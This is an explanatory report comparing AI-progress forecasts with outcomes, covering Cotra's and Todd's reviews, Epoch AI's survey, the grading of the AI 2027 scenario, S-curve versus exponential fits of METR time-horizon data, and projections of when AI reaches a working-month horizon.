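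In *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra scored ten forecasts about specific tasks. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while video was roughly on track. In January she had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to turn a one-paragraph request into a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters. By mid-August she had found no clear example, but she still expected one by December.

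Cotra also gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write such a paper.

### Todd's review

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

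Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030. The more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

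Forecasts for 2025 alone were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests operating a computer from its screen (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and for a cybersecurity test (62%, 82%). Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high (88%, 80.9%).

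Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success.

Extrapolating the odds would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath, though. The record rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the record would have been about 55% by September 2026, but it was 94%.

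Some well-known forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to about 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that notable predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, and adds that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

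Many of the low forecasts in Todd's review missed the same event, the faster growth since 2024, so they aren't independent evidence that people always underestimate AI. If forecasters add a margin to every prediction to correct for underestimation, their predictions could be too high if growth slows.

### Why several curves fit the same data

A trend can look exponential for years and then level off or grow faster. The table shows four invented time horizons, in hours. Each starts at one hour and first doubles after about six months. In the last column, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

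| Months | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 36 | 39 | 60 | 64 | 124 |
| 60 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 | about 11,700 |

After 18 months, the highest value is only 20% above the lowest. METR's data couldn't reliably show such a small difference, since individual horizon estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. After five years, the highest value is more than 100 times the lowest.

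The last curve becomes infinite after ten years, because its ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. Kwa and colleagues explain that an AI's 50% time horizon could actually become infinite, if the AI succeeded at least half the time on every task that experts can do, however long.

The formula for an S-curve shows why early data can't reveal its ceiling:

horizon = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

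K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is time, and m is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as:

horizon = K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately an exponential that starts at K × e^(−rm), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the time of the midpoint. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that starting value unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later almost equally well.

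Forecasters can sometimes estimate a trend's upper limit from information other than the trend itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the example of an epidemic, in which total cases follow an S-curve. The total is limited by the number of people who can catch the disease, which researchers can estimate before growth slows. No one has a comparable figure for the longest task an AI could complete.

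#### What the fits show

METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR considers an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed METR's exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

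That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. The first method gives most weight to the few models with the longest horizons and almost none to the early ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

Later results don't fit the S-curve that Ge and colleagues published on 4 February 2026. Its midpoint is in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so this one should level off at about four hours. Later that month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and even the estimate's lower bound was above four.

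Their broader argument is still plausible. They suggest that AI progress comes from a series of technologies, each following its own S-curve. Basic language models improved quickly and then slowed, and reasoning became the main source of progress. If these gains multiply, total progress can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Extending the trend therefore assumes that someone will invent the next technology before gains from the current ones slow too much.

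Ge and colleagues estimated that improvement in reasoning would start to slow after June 2026. They said their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a slowdown. METR still found exponential growth in November, but that is too soon to rule out a slowdown.

### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach it from the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon must grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings. The time this takes is:

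time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

The table uses METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months and its recent doubling time of 3.6 months. It also shows the effect of starting with a horizon that is 2.3 times too long or too short, an error Reich considered possible.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
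| 28 hours | 18 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours | 27 months | 14 months |
| 5.2 hours | 35 months | 18 months |

From a starting horizon of 12 hours, the slower rate reaches a working month in spring 2028 and the faster one in spring 2027. The choice of rate moves the date by 13 months, while a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon moves it by four to eight months.

The growth rate matters even more for distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, and the two rates give dates 25 months apart. The same error in the starting horizon still moves the date by only four to eight months.

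METR's November results provide an early check. Extrapolating nine months from February gives a horizon of 29 hours at the slower rate and 68 hours at the faster one. A 40-hour working week falls between them, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues predicted that a model would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. The interval didn't allow for future changes in the trend. They thought limits on computing power could slow growth and AI's help with research could speed it up. They also thought training models to work as agents might have given a one-off boost.

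### Effects outside benchmarks

Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have had mixed results. In the survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined figure at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

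The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment so far. This is a weak test of their skill, because anyone who assumed little would change would also have been right.

Benchmarks are easier to forecast than revenue or employment because they have fixed questions, and new models provide scores every few weeks. Revenue and employment also depend on prices, laws and how quickly people change the way they work. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

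Even a correct forecast of the time horizon doesn't show how much work AI will take over. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex. Suppose an AI needs help ten times on a project, and each problem takes a person 12 minutes to fix. If a better model needs help five times but each problem takes 20 minutes, the person's work falls only from 120 minutes to 100.
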